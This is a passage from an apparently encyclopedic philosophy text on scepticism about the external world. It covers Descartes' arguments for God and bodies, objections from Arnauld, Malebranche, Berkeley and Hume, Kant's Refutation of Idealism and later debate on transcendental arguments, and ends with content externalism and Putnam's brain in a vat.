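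Mersenne and his friends denied this. They argued that a person can start from his own degree of perfection and think of ever higher degrees, just as he can think of ever greater heat or light. Descartes answered that he could not do this if God had not given him the power. When he counts, he said, he recognises that there is always a larger number than any he will reach, so he must have received the power to think this from something more perfect than himself.

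This reply is unconvincing. A child can understand that the numbers never end by learning a short rule, that one can always add one more. Similarly, a finite person could form the idea of an unlimited being by thinking of knowledge and power and removing their limits. Descartes himself says that he understands the infinite without fully grasping it. If his idea is only a limited understanding of something unlimited, it is hard to see why only an unlimited being could have caused it.

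The objectors also suggested that Descartes might have learned the idea from books or friends. He replied that he would then ask where those people had got it. His reply shows that learning does not explain where the idea first came from, but it does not rule out that somebody once constructed it.

Descartes told Mersenne's group that the causal principle was the only basis anyone had ever had for believing in things outside the mind. If so, a sceptic who rejects it blocks the proof of God and also removes the reason Descartes thinks people have for supposing that fires cause their ideas of fires.

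### Why a perfect God allows mistakes

If a perfect God made Descartes, it is puzzling that Descartes makes mistakes. In the First Meditation, he had used his mistakes as a reason to doubt that he had such a maker. In the Fourth, he explains them by distinguishing two faculties. His intellect only presents ideas, and his will accepts them, rejects them or withholds judgement. His intellect is limited, but he can use his will on anything, and he goes wrong when he judges matters he does not understand.

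Descartes gives two examples. When he asked whether anything existed, he saw that his asking showed that he existed, and a great light in his intellect led to a great inclination in his will. When he asks whether his thinking nature is the same as bodily nature, he finds no convincing reason for either answer, so he should withhold judgement. If he guesses, he misuses his will, even if the guess is correct.

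On this account, God is responsible only for beliefs that Descartes cannot help holding. While Descartes clearly and distinctly perceives something, he cannot help believing it, so God would be to blame if it were false. A perfect God is not to blame for anything, and this is how Descartes proves the truth rule, that whatever he clearly and distinctly perceives is true.

Michael Della Rocca argues that the proof is circular. Descartes assumes that we should assent only to clear and distinct perceptions, and the natural reason is that they are guaranteed to be true, which is what he is trying to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that Descartes instead relies on his initial resolution to withhold assent from whatever he could doubt, since clear and distinct perceptions are the only ones he cannot doubt while he has them. That reply seems adequate, and it shows how much the argument depends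 on his being unable to withhold assent.

Descartes' explanation of error has a more serious weakness. He admits that God could have left him free and still prevented every mistake, either by giving him a clear understanding of everything he would think about or by making him always remember to withhold judgement when he lacked one. He suggests the universe as a whole may be better for having some parts that can make mistakes. But if God may let people make mistakes for the good of the whole, God may also have a reason for making some falsehood irresistible to them.

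Mersenne's group made the related objection that God might deceive us for our own good, as doctors deceive their patients and fathers their children. Descartes agreed that God can speak untruths through prophets, since such untruths involve no malice. He denied that our clearest judgements could be false in this way, because we would have no clearer judgements or other faculty with which to correct them. This explains why such a deception would be especially bad for us, but it does not show that a God with a good purpose could never allow it.

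### Arnauld's circle

Arnauld asked how Descartes could avoid reasoning in a circle. Descartes must already be sure that God exists before he can be sure that whatever he clearly and distinctly perceives is true, but he is sure that God exists only because he clearly and distinctly perceives it.

Descartes answered by distinguishing what we are perceiving clearly now from what we remember having perceived clearly. While we attend to the proof of God, we are sure that God exists. Afterwards we rely on remembering that we perceived this clearly, and that memory is enough only if we know that God exists and is not a deceiver.

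Most Descartes scholars think that he escapes the circle, but they disagree about how. Some, including Anthony Kenny and Margaret Wilson, think that the deceiver hypothesis never casts doubt on a few truths, such as the cogito and the premises of the proof of God. Descartes can then prove God's existence from these truths without using the truth rule, which he needs only for the rest of his beliefs. These scholars can cite a passage in the Third Meditation about the "natural light", his name for the mind's power to see that something is evident. Descartes says there that whatever the natural light shows him, for example that he exists if he is doubting, cannot be doubted, because no faculty that might contradict it could be as trustworthy.

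If they are right, the cogito is perfect knowledge as soon as Descartes reaches it. An atheist could then have perfect knowledge of his own existence, though the atheist geometer would still lack perfect knowledge of his theorem about triangles.

The difficulty is explaining why these truths are safe when arithmetic is not. A deceiver who could mislead Descartes about whether two and three make five could presumably mislead him about whether a cause must have as much reality as its effect, which most people find much less obvious. Descartes also lists his own existence, along with two and three making five, among the things he cannot doubt while he thinks about them. He then says that until he has settled whether God exists and can deceive, he can never be quite certain about anything else.

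Other scholars, including Edwin Curley and James Van Cleve, think that the deceiver threatens every truth, including the cogito. Descartes accepts the premises about God only because he cannot refuse them while he attends to them, so he does not need to assume the truth rule. His own existence is just as impossible to doubt while he thinks about it. But once he stops attending to it, he can wonder whether his mind is so badly made that even its most evident thoughts are false. On this view, the cogito is not perfect knowledge until he knows that God exists, so the atheist geometer knows his own existence no better than he knows his theorem.

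This fits the Fifth Meditation better, where Descartes says that without knowledge of God nothing can ever be perfectly known. But on this reading, the doubt returns when he stops attending to his proof of God and only remembers that it seemed evident. Michael Ayers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, asks what value there is in "such a momentary triumph over scepticism".

Lex Newman and Alan Nelson suggest that Descartes meant his readers to reach a point where they no longer need a proof of God's existence. In the Fifth Meditation, he argues that a supremely perfect being must have every perfection, that existence is a perfection, and that we cannot think of God without existence, just as we cannot think of a mountain without a valley. He told Mersenne's group that people who spend long enough contemplating God will find God's existence as self-evident as the fact that two is even. Someone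 who reached that point could no more suppose that a deceiver had made him than that he does not exist.

This would solve Ayers's problem only for people who find God's existence self-evident, and a sceptic who asks for a proof does not. Bernard Williams thought the real trouble with Descartes' system was the proofs of God rather than the circle. He considered the proofs invalid and unconvincing even to people who are attending to them.

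*Descartes's Critique of the Atheist Geometer* (Klein 2000) discusses a further problem with Descartes' method of persuasion. The Fifth Meditation invites readers to move from the certainty of mathematics to God, whose existence should be at least as certain. Yet Descartes denies that an atheist's mathematics is certain. He can reply that geometry and God's existence are equally evident while one attends to them, and that only lasting certainty requires God. But the atheist could accept geometry and the cogito without going on to accept God's existence. As Klein reads him, Descartes finally blames the atheist's will for this, so his reply to atheism is a moral one.

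Harry Frankfurt proposed that Descartes had the more modest aim of showing that reason, properly used, never gives us grounds to distrust it. This need not be circular, since we have to use reason to find out where it leads. Frankfurt at first added that by "truth" Descartes meant only that our beliefs fit together, but he later withdrew this because Descartes always explains truth as agreement with reality. He was right to do so, since a person's beliefs about bodies could fit together perfectly even if there were no bodies.

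### Heat that comes against one's will

At the start of the Sixth Meditation, Descartes thinks he knows that he and God exist. If his proof of God's existence works, solipsism is already false, but matter may still not exist.

In the Third Meditation, Descartes rejects the obvious argument for matter, which is that sensations are involuntary and so must come from bodies. Sitting by the fire, he feels the heat whether he wants to or not, so it seems natural to conclude that it comes from the fire. But the heat might come from an unknown faculty of his own mind, as he suspects his dreams do.

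In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes first tries an argument from imagination. He can picture a triangle or, with some effort, a pentagon. He cannot picture a figure with a thousand sides, although he understands it equally well. The most convenient explanation is that imagining involves a body and pure understanding does not. This makes the existence of bodies only probable, which is not enough for him. "The external world as the best explanation of experience" discusses philosophers who accept a probable conclusion.

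He therefore returns to sensation, and this time he has God and an account of the mind to help him:

1. Descartes receives sensations, so something has the power to produce them.
2. This power is not in his mind.
3. It must therefore be in a body, in God, or in some other created thing nobler than a body.
4. God has given him a strong inclination to believe that his sensations come from bodies, and no faculty for discovering that they come from anything else.
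5. If they came from anything else, God would be a deceiver.
6. God is not a deceiver.
7. Therefore bodies exist.

The second premise rules out the hidden faculty. Descartes wrote to Mersenne in 1640 that nothing can be in his mind without his being aware of it, because the mind is distinct from the body and its essence is to think. If he were producing the heat himself, he would be aware of doing so, and he is not.

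Descartes argues that mind and body are distinct because he can clearly and distinctly understand himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and a body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He holds that God could create separately whatever he himself can understand separately in this way, so mind and body are two things. Arnauld objected that someone can clearly understand that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle, yet doubt or even deny Pythagoras' theorem. It does not follow that the theorem could fail for a right-angled triangle.

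Descartes replied that a mind and a body are each complete things that could exist alone, whereas a ratio between squares is not a thing. He said he needed to know only enough about the mind to see that it was complete, not everything about it. But anyone who suspects that thinking is something brains do will doubt that he could learn that the mind is complete by reflecting on his own thoughts.

Arnauld also denied that we are aware of everything in our minds. He said that an infant in the womb has the power to think but is not aware of having it. Descartes answered that we need not be aware of our powers until we use them, but are always aware of what our minds are doing. His argument needs only the second claim, because producing a sensation of heat would be something his mind was doing. But that is still a strong claim. The cases of the woman who slowly warms up one morning and the people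 surprised by the playing card suggest that we miss some of what we feel, and we may well miss even more of what produces those feelings.

Dreams are a particular difficulty because people are not aware of making them up. Descartes believed that disturbances in the brain cause dreams, so he can say that they too come from outside the mind. But he cannot use that explanation against a sceptic until he has shown that brains exist. If the sceptic suggests that the mind produces dreams without noticing, Descartes can reply only with his theory of the mind. If that theory is wrong and the thinker is a brain, at least one body exists, but the brain might still produce all its sensations itself.

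Hume thought no argument could settle the matter. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he says that whether external objects produce our perceptions is a question of fact, and that only experience can answer such questions. But experience gives us only perceptions, he argues, so we cannot observe what connects them to objects. He concludes that on this question experience "is, and must be entirely silent".

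Descartes would agree that experience alone cannot settle whether bodies exist, which is why he relies on his ideas of mind, body and God. Hume thought this approach was hopeless as well, and called the appeal to God's truthfulness "a very unexpected circuit". He argued that if the reliability of the senses depended on God's truthfulness, they would never mislead us. Descartes can reply, from the Fourth Meditation, that God allows mistakes which we can avoid or correct. Hume added that anyone who doubts the external world will be at a loss to prove God's existence, but Descartes' proof starts from his idea of God and does not assume that the world exists.

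Hume's deeper disagreement with Descartes is about causes. Hume held that nobody can tell what causes what by reason alone, since before we have experience of a thing we can imagine it producing anything. If he is right, Descartes cannot know by reason alone that his idea of God had a perfect cause, or that his sensations must come from something at least as real as a body.

### God, bodies or something else

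Even if something outside Descartes' mind produces his sensations, he still has to show that bodies produce them. He relies on his strong inclination to believe this. But he does not say that he clearly and distinctly perceives it, so his rule that whatever he perceives in that way is true does not apply.

Some commentators think that Descartes lowers his standards here and settles for probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is hard to believe, because he has just rejected the argument from imagination for being merely probable. It suggests that he relies on a broader rule, that he is not in error when he has a natural inclination to believe something and God has given him no faculty for correcting the belief if it is false. He can clearly perceive that he has the inclination even though he does not clearly perceive any bodies.

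Descartes needs the part about correction because he thinks natural inclinations often mislead us. A patient with dropsy, a disease that swells the body with fluid, feels thirsty when drinking will harm him. Descartes explains that a dry throat usually means the body needs water, so God has given us the most useful arrangement even though it sometimes fails. He also denies that the fire contains anything resembling the heat he feels. He regards the common assumption that it does as a careless habit that his intellect can correct, but he knows of no faculty that could correct the belief in bodies.

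Even so, the broader rule does not follow from his own account of error. According to the Fourth Meditation, a person who affirms something he could have withheld judgement on is solely responsible if he is wrong. Descartes has withheld judgement about bodies for five Meditations, so he is able to do it. God could therefore let the inclination be false without being responsible for his mistake.

The French priest and philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, who admired Descartes, made this objection in the explanations he added to *The Search after Truth* (1674–75). He thought Descartes had given the strongest proof of bodies that reason can provide, but not a strict demonstration. We are strongly inclined to believe in bodies, but nothing compels us to, and on Descartes' own principles we should give full assent only when we cannot refuse it. Malebranche believed that God alone truly causes our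 sensations, and that bodies are only the occasions for them. God could therefore destroy the material world and still give us all the experiences we have now.

Malebranche relied on faith instead. He argued that since Scripture says God created the heavens and the earth, bodies exist. A sceptic will reply that we learn of Scripture by seeing a book, which is a body. Malebranche answered that even if the book and the prophets were only appearances, they would still teach us that God made a world. This persuades only someone who already believes that those appearances carry a message from God, and it doesn't help a person who can rely only on his own conscious thinking.

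The Irish philosopher George Berkeley went further in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). He agreed that he does not choose what he sees, so something else must cause it. But he argued that this cause is a mind, and the order and steadiness of what he sees persuaded him that it is God. He thought dreams show that we could have all our present ideas without any bodies, and he noted that those who believe in matter admit they cannot explain how it acts on a mind. He added that if there were no matter, we would have the same reasons for believing in it that we have now.

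Descartes would say that Berkeley's God is a deceiver, because God has inclined us to believe in bodies that do not exist. Berkeley answered this charge in *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713). He argued that we can hold God responsible for a belief only if God has revealed it to us or made it so evident that we cannot withhold assent, and he denied that God had done either for matter. He thought that a fire is real and consists of the ideas of light and heat that God gives us in a regular order. He denied the existence of the unthinking substance that philosophers suppose lies behind those ideas.

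Whether Berkeley's God deceives us therefore depends on what people are naturally inclined to believe. If they believe only that there is a fire, Berkeley can say that they are right. If, as Descartes says, they believe that something unthinking sends them the heat, then Berkeley's God has let them be mistaken. Even then, Descartes' argument works only if we cannot correct the belief. Berkeley thought he had corrected it by arguing that the notion of unthinking matter makes no sense. Descartes could reply that Berkeley's arguments are bad, but he would have to examine them rather than simply appeal to God's honesty.

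### What the proof leaves open

Even if the whole argument works, Descartes concludes only that bodies exist, and he warns that they may not all be as his senses present them. He is confident that they have the properties he understands clearly and distinctly, the mathematical ones such as size and shape, but he does not claim that they have the colours and smells he perceives.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the proof does not show that Descartes has the body he seems to have. Something material causes his sensations, but it could be the equipment that keeps a brain alive in a vat. He has also not yet shown that he is awake, so the sheet of paper he seems to hold may not exist. He leaves the question of whether he is awake to the memory test at the end of the book.

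Descartes argues that he has a human body by appealing again to nature, which he says teaches him nothing more emphatically than that he has a body which needs food when he is hungry and is harmed when he feels pain. He is joined to this body more closely than a sailor is to a ship, because a sailor sees damage to his ship but does not feel it. If God never lets us hold a false natural belief that we cannot correct, then Descartes cannot have been a brain in a vat all his life, since such a brain could never discover its mistake. But a reader who thinks he could have withheld judgement about bodies in general will say that he could also have withheld it about his own.

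## Kant's argument from awareness of oneself in time

Descartes inferred that bodies cause his sensations, and he relied on God to justify the inference. Kant thought he could prove that external things exist without relying on God or inferring the causes of sensations. He argued that people could not know the order of their own experiences in time unless they perceived lasting things in space. He set out the proof in the "Refutation of Idealism", a few pages he added to the second edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787.

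Critics had given Kant reasons to write the Refutation of Idealism. Bader recounts in *The role of Kant's Refutation of Idealism* that an early review likened Kant's philosophy to Berkeley's, and that the German philosopher Friedrich Jacobi claimed Kant's arguments had failed and philosophy would have to make room for faith. In his new preface, Kant called it a "scandal to philosophy and to human reason in general" that we must accept the existence of things outside us merely on faith. Moore later answered this complaint with a much shorter proof, discussed in "Knowing the world without first proving it from within".

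### The idealist who grants only "I am"

Kant uses "idealism" here for any view on which objects in space are doubtful or unreal. He thinks Berkeley makes them imaginary, and that Kant's own theory of space, earlier in the book, has removed the grounds for doing so. He aims the new proof mainly at the "problematic" idealist, whom he identifies with Descartes. This idealist accepts only "I am" as beyond doubt, and says that nobody can prove from their own existence that anything exists outside them. Kant considers this position reasonable until someone finds a proof.

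The description fits Descartes only in the middle of the *Meditations*. In the First Meditation he doubts much more than outer things, and by the Sixth he thinks he has proved that bodies exist. In *Kant and Mendelssohn about Idealism*, de Sá Pereira (2025) says there is no evidence that Kant read Descartes firsthand. Following the Kant scholar Corey Dyck, he argues that Kant's real opponent was the German philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, whose *Morgenstunden* (1785) contains a dialogue between an idealist and a dualist. Both assume that we are directly aware only of our own mental states. The dualist also assumes that these states change, and asks whether material things cause the changes. Kant's proof works much better against someone who accepts that mental states change than against the Descartes of the First Meditation, who doubts his memory as well.

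### The proof and Kant's correction

Kant's thesis is that a person's consciousness of their own existence in time proves that there are objects in space outside them. He does not try to derive this from "I am" alone. That thought can accompany all of a person's thinking, he says, and it includes the existence of a thinker, but it gives no knowledge of that thinker. He starts from something richer, a person's awareness that their experiences came in a certain order. He uses "representation" for any mental state that presents something, such as a perception, a memory or an image. In outline, he argues:

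1. I am conscious of my own existence as having a definite order in time.
2. I can place anything in time only by relating it to something lasting that I perceive.
3. This lasting thing cannot be something in me.
4. So I can perceive it only through a thing outside me, and not through a mere representation of such a thing.
5. So I can be conscious of my existence in time only if there are actual things that I perceive outside me.
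6. Therefore, in being conscious of my existence in time, I am immediately conscious of things outside me.

In the proof, Kant supports step 3 by saying that he can determine his own existence in time only through the lasting thing, but he does not explain why this means the lasting thing cannot be part of his mind. In the preface, he admits that the wording is obscure and replaces the sentence. There he says that everything he can find in himself to fix his place in time is a representation, and that representations themselves need something lasting and distinct from them, against which he can determine how they change.

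Kant expects the objection that we are immediately conscious only of our representations of outer things, not of the things themselves. He answers that a representation of something lasting need not itself last. A glance at a mountain, for example, is over in a second, but it represents something that was there before and will be there afterwards.

Descartes would have offered his own mind as the lasting thing. Jonathan Vogel says that the Refutation fails if a person can directly know that their own self persists through change. Davenport tries to answer his objections in *Kant's Refutation of Idealism and Fourth Paralogism*. Kant, like Hume, denied that anyone finds such a self by looking inward. He thought that inner experience is in constant flux and that "I" expresses only a thought, with nothing in it as durable as the solidity we perceive in matter. Kant seems right about introspection.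 Lichtenberg's critics found it hard to show even that a present thought has a thinker, let alone a lasting one.

If Kant's proof works, we perceive outer things immediately and can know our own inner history only by means of them. This reverses the idealist's view that we know our minds immediately and have to infer outer things as causes, which is risky because the cause might lie in us.

### Cold, then warm

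Suppose a woman comes in from the snow one morning and sits down by a fire. That evening she remembers feeling cold and feeling warm, and judges that she felt cold first.

The feelings must have come at different times, since she could not have been cold all over and warm all over at once. But they don't show which came first, because she would have had the same two feelings if she had started the day by the fire and then gone out into the snow. Both memories are in her mind together this evening, so the order in which she recalls them does not settle it either. She also cannot perceive time itself to see when each feeling occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Arguments* (2009) cites the American philosopher Paul Guyer's point that memories do not display the time the way television sports broadcasts often do.

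But she can remember that the log on the fire was whole when she felt cold and half burnt when she felt warm. Burnt logs don't become whole again, so the cold came first. She could also have used the sun, which was lower in the sky when she was cold. Kant gives the sun's motion relative to objects on the earth as an example of how we tell time.

Guyer and another American philosopher, Georges Dicker, read the whole argument as being about how people know the order of their past experiences. On this reading, being aware of the order means getting it right. Dicker argues that the woman can do this only by reference to something lasting that she perceives, and that because neither her conscious states nor time itself can be that thing, she must perceive lasting objects in space. This reading makes Kant's second step much more plausible, because we do date our experiences by the sun, pendulums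 and the vibrations of caesium atoms, and no process in the mind seems to be as regular.

Vogel objected that someone who is comfortable now and remembers being cold can tell which feeling came first without a clock. Davenport replies that a pair of opposite feelings does not show which came first. That reply works if both feelings are remembered, but in Vogel's case one is present. Dicker responds better by granting that we can know by introspection alone that a remembered experience came before the present one, and limiting Kant's argument to the order of past experiences.

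Guyer and the American philosopher Henry Allison disagree about how the lasting object lets her date her feelings. Guyer thinks she must judge that the object's successive states caused her feelings, as the fire caused her warmth. Allison thinks the object need only be a background against which she dates them. She can use the sun to tell that the cold came first, even though the sun had nothing to do with her getting warm. Allison's account seems closer to how people use clocks.

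### Whether memory is enough

Some memories contain their own order. The British philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave the example of hearing the word "mad". Someone who remembers it knows without a clock that the "m" came before the "d", because otherwise they would remember hearing "dam". Dicker accepts the example but says that we cannot order most of our past experiences this way. A chain of such memories, each overlapping the next, might connect the snow to the fire, but the woman does not remember her morning as an unbroken chain, and few people could produce one for last week.

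Dicker's reply relies on what human memory happens to be like. A creature with a clock built into its experience would not need the sun to work out when its experiences occurred, but Dicker is content to say that we are not such creatures. Andrew Chignell worries that Kant wanted more, since our perception of objects in space would then also be only a contingent fact about us. A contingent fact would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether there is an external world.

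A more damaging objection is that the sceptic can doubt memory too. Bertrand Russell suggested that, for all he could tell, he had been born five minutes ago. If the same were true of the woman, she never felt cold this morning and has no order of experiences to explain. A deceiver who could make her seem to see the fire could also make her seem to remember the morning.

Kant could start from something the sceptic cannot doubt, such as how things seem to her now. But she does not need an external object such as the sun to know that she feels warm now, or even, as Dicker concedes, that whatever she remembers came before now. She does need something lasting to know the order of her past experiences, but she knows that order only if her memory is reliable. Bader similarly thinks that Kant has to assume substantial knowledge of inner experience. He thinks this assumption is fair against people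 who doubt only external things, but that an argument relying on it does not refute Descartes' most extreme doubts.

### Dating one's feelings by a dream

Even a person who trusts her memory might be dating her feelings by a fire she only dreamed. In a note to the proof, Kant admits that people in dreams and delusions seem to perceive outer things that do not exist, but he replies that this happens only because the imagination reproduces what they have perceived outside them before. He says he had to prove only that inner experience in general requires outer experience in general. The proof is therefore compatible with the woman's having dreamed this particular fire. To find out whether a particular experience is imaginary, one has to check how it fits with the rest of one's experience, much as in Descartes' memory test at the end of the *Meditations*.

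Kant's claim about imagination in this argument is hard to accept. Descartes had made a similar suggestion about dreams, but came to doubt it when he considered a deceiving God. Davenport finds a similar argument in the first edition of the *Critique*, and objects that Kant assumes what he needs to prove, namely that dreams and demons must take their materials from true perceptions.

The sceptic can therefore describe a woman who has been dreaming all her life, but in an orderly dream where the sun rises before it sets and logs burn down. If she remembers being cold when the dreamed log was whole and warm when it was half burnt, she can correctly work out which feeling came first, even though the log does not exist.

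The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point with a digital clock that merely appears in the corner of someone's field of consciousness, which might let them date their experiences as well as a real clock in space would. James Van Cleve suggested that even a series of momentary flashes, each giving the date and time, would do. Dicker replies that we have nothing like this in our minds. But according to Berkeley we do, because the sun is a regular series of ideas. If he is right, people have always successfully dated their experiences by their ideas.

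Kant could answer that the dreamed log is only a series of passing representations, so the dreamer would need something lasting to order them too. But someone looking at a real log also has only passing glimpses of it. She orders them by the rule that logs burn down, and the dreamer can use the same rule. This seems to be the most serious objection to the proof, because someone can accept everything Kant says about the feelings of cold and warmth and still raise it.

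### What Kant means by "outside me"

Kant held that space belongs to the way humans perceive things, not to things as they are apart from us, which he called things in themselves. So "outside me" could mean either "in space" or "independent of my mind", and scholars disagree about which he was trying to prove.

In the first edition of the Critique, Kant had answered the idealist by saying that bodies are appearances in space, that we perceive them immediately, and that space itself is in us. Bader points out that, for all this shows, each person's imagination could still have produced everything in their own space. On Bader's reading, Kant wrote the Refutation to show that at least some of what we perceive in space has a counterpart that does not depend on the perceiver. Bader thinks a successful proof would also show that there are things in themselves, because something must ground those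 counterparts.

Allison, by contrast, thinks the lasting thing is only an object in space as human beings experience it. Guyer thinks Kant ultimately wanted to prove that things wholly independent of the self exist, and that he did so only in later private notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant's Transcendental Idealism* rejects Guyer's view of what Kant intended.

On Allison's reading, Kant can still say, as Berkeley cannot, that real objects can differ from how they look to anyone. Berkeley says that someone who sees an oar in water as bent makes no mistake about what they immediately see. For Kant they are mistaken, because a bent oar does not fit the causal laws that connect the rest of experience. But the woman could date her feelings just as easily by the sun as Berkeley conceives it, so the proof gives her no reason to believe in the sun as Kant conceives it.

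Kant does not show that the senses are generally right, even on the strongest reading. O'Connor (2006), in *A Missing Step in Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, describes a sceptic who denies that we can know our representations correspond to the external world, but does not deny that this world exists. He argues that Kant shows at most that awareness of oneself in time requires outer objects. To answer this sceptic, Kant would also have to show that those objects determine what we represent.

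### Stroud's objection

Kant's argument is what philosophers call a transcendental argument. Such arguments start from something the sceptic accepts, such as self-awareness, and try to show that this would be impossible unless what the sceptic doubts were true. The English philosopher P. F. Strawson revived the method in 1959. He started from the fact that we think of the world as containing objects in a single system of space and time, and argued that objects must continue to exist when nobody perceives them.

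In 1968 the Canadian philosopher Barry Stroud raised an objection that has dominated the subject since. *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty* (de Sá Pereira, 2022) sets out the steps. To think of the world as Strawson describes, a woman must be able to recognise objects she has met before, for instance by judging that the fire she comes back to is the one she left. This requires criteria, such as whether the fire is in the same hearth and looks much the same. But a fire could satisfy her criteria and still be a different fire, or an illusion. Strawson therefore needs the further premise that if she knows her best criteria are satisfied, she knows that objects continue to exist unperceived.

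Stroud called this a verification principle. It is controversial, and anyone entitled to use it could refute the sceptic by looking at the fire, without a transcendental argument. Without the principle, Stroud said, a transcendental argument could prove at most that we must *believe* that there are material objects. *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments* (2023), which rejects the conclusion that many philosophers have drawn from this objection, describes the objection as a substitution. Whenever someone claims that a fact is necessary for thought or experience, the sceptic can substitute belief in that fact.

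Stroud's objection applies to the woman by the fire. If she believes that she saw a log burn down, she can work out the order in which she had her feelings, whether or not the belief is true.

This objection does not affect the cogito, because anyone who believes that she exists is right. But if she thinks "there are no bodies", her thinking it does not make it false unless thinking requires a body, and nobody has shown that without relying on beliefs that the doubt suspends.

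### Settling for belief

Many philosophers responded by making transcendental arguments more modest. Stroud himself later argued that if we think of the world as independent of us, we must also think of it as containing lasting things. He added that we could never discover that people believe this but are mistaken, though he did not claim that this made the belief true.

The British philosopher Robert Stern used modest arguments against a different sceptic, who says that our belief in outer things does not fit with our other beliefs. Stern replied that it does fit if it is necessary for other beliefs that we cannot do without. Mark Sacks objected that we could hardly go on feeling justified in a belief while admitting that it might well be false. His objection has some force, but people often hold beliefs that they admit could be false, and this is a problem only when they have no reason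 to think the beliefs true. Stern's kind of argument shows that a belief is indispensable, which is not obviously a reason to think it true.

Anthony Brueckner thought that Stroud's concessions supported more than a modest conclusion. He reasoned that if we must take people to be interacting with lasting objects whenever we credit them with beliefs, then we cannot conceive of a world where people have our beliefs but there are no such objects. That is some evidence that no such world is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this defeats Stroud's original objection, since what we must suppose about people may still be false. The section "The argument from what thoughts are about" covers arguments that try to show that our thoughts themselves would be different without an external world.

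Stern (2007), in *Transcendental Arguments*, gives a different reason for modesty. He denies Stroud has shown that every transcendental argument can establish only what we must believe, but he sees no reason to prefer such an argument to the evidence of the senses when the question is how things are. A sceptic will not accept the evidence of the senses, and the woman needed Kant's proof only because she would not trust her eyes. But each premise of the proof seems easier to doubt than the fire she sees.

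### A recent defence

De Sá Pereira thinks that Kant can meet Stroud's objection. He reads the lasting thing as something wholly independent of the mind, and supports step 3 with a regress:

1. The woman cannot perceive the order of her feelings of cold and warmth, so she needs something that lasts through both.
2. Suppose that this is another representation, such as an image of the sun.
3. That representation is also in time, so she needs something else to place it in relation to the two feelings.
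4. If that is a representation too, the same problem arises again, and so on without end.
5. So the lasting thing must exist independently of her mind and appear to her as something lasting in space.

He adds that the sceptic cannot reject the starting point, because in asking whether things continue to exist outside her, she assumes she has had successive experiences. But a sceptic can ask whether anything exists outside her *now* without assuming anything about the past.

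The regress does not support the conclusion either. The woman has to perceive the sun to date her feelings by it, and her perceptions are in time as well. If every item in time needs another to date it, she is no better off with a real sun than with a dreamed one. But if she can stop the regress, perhaps because she hears "mad" as a single ordered whole or knows that the sun rises before it sets, the dreamer can stop it in the same way.

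De Sá Pereira says that the argument would not work against someone who suspects that most of our beliefs are false. It would show that something exists independently of the mind, but not what it is like in itself. So even if he is right, the woman would have refuted solipsism without learning whether the thing that appears to her as a fire is anything like one or is instead Descartes' deceiver.

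### Heidegger on the demand for a proof

Kant called it a scandal that philosophers still lacked a proof of things outside us. In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger replied that the real scandal was that they kept expecting and attempting one. He thought Kant had kept Descartes' starting point by beginning with what is "in me" and asking what must exist outside to go with it. For Heidegger, to exist as a human being is already to be involved with things and other people, rather than to begin as an isolated mind that must then find its way to a world. Someone who puts a log on the fire, for example, does not first notice sensations and conclude that there is a log. The sceptic can reply that a lifelong dreamer would be just as absorbed in tending her fire. Heidegger would say that the sceptic has again assumed an isolated subject, the one who has the dream. But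 he has to show that such a subject is impossible, and even an accurate description of how people ordinarily live does not show that.

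## The argument from what thoughts are about

Stroud's sceptic grants that the woman by the fire must believe in the fire, and denies only that this makes the belief true. Some philosophers think this grants too much, because a person could not believe in a fire, or even wonder whether there was one, without a suitable world around them. In 1981 Hilary Putnam used this idea to argue that anyone who can ask whether they have always been a brain in a vat has not always been one. In 1991 Michael McKinsey used it in an argument that seems to lead from "I am thinking that water is wet" to the existence of water, though he took this result as a sign of a mistake somewhere in the argument.

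### An ant, a planet and a salad

Both arguments rely on content externalism, the view that what people think about depends on their surroundings. Putnam's *Brains in a vat*, the first chapter of his book *Reason, Truth and History*, starts with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would agree that the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict him. The trail's shape alone does not make it represent him, and Putnam thought the same about words and mental images. He held that nobody can refer to trees, for example, without some causal contact with trees or with things they could use to describe trees.

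In the 1970s Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, which is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes just like water. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact double on Twin Earth (ignoring the different liquids in their bodies). When Oscar says "water is wet", he is talking about H₂O, and when his double says it, he is talking about XYZ. Putnam thought this was already true in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. The American philosopher Tyler Burge and others extended the point from words to thoughts. If Oscar's remark is about H₂O, so is the belief it expresses, and his double has a different belief although nothing inside their heads differs.

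There are real cases too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), "chicory" and "endive" swap meanings between British and American English. A Briton and an American who cannot tell the two plants apart may both think "chicory is delicious" but be thinking about different ones.

Some philosophers, including Searle, reject externalism. Others accept it but think that Oscar and his double share a second, "narrow" kind of content, which does not depend on their surroundings.

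Descartes' doubt assumes that he could have all his present beliefs, falsely, in a world without bodies. Externalism calls this assumption into question. A mind that had never had contact with fire, or with anything else in our world, might be unable to believe, even falsely, that it is sitting by a fire. It would have some other belief, or none.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* describes the resulting dilemma. Oscar can imagine worlds in which he would have the same sensations but different thoughts. If he cannot tell which thoughts he has without investigating his surroundings, he does not know his own mind in the way people ordinarily suppose. If he can tell, it seems he can also work out, without investigating, that he is not in any of those other worlds.

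The encyclopedia also notes that the main arguments for externalism take our ordinary beliefs for granted. Someone who has suspended belief in lakes, chemists and other speakers of English may ask why they should accept a theory that depends on their existence. This difficulty affects both arguments.

### Putnam's vat

In the usual brain-in-a-vat story, a scientist removes someone's brain and connects it to a computer. In Putnam's version, every thinking being is and always has been a brain in a vat. There is no scientist, and the machinery that tends the brains exists by chance. The computer gives the brains a shared hallucination, so when one seems to speak, the others seem to hear it.

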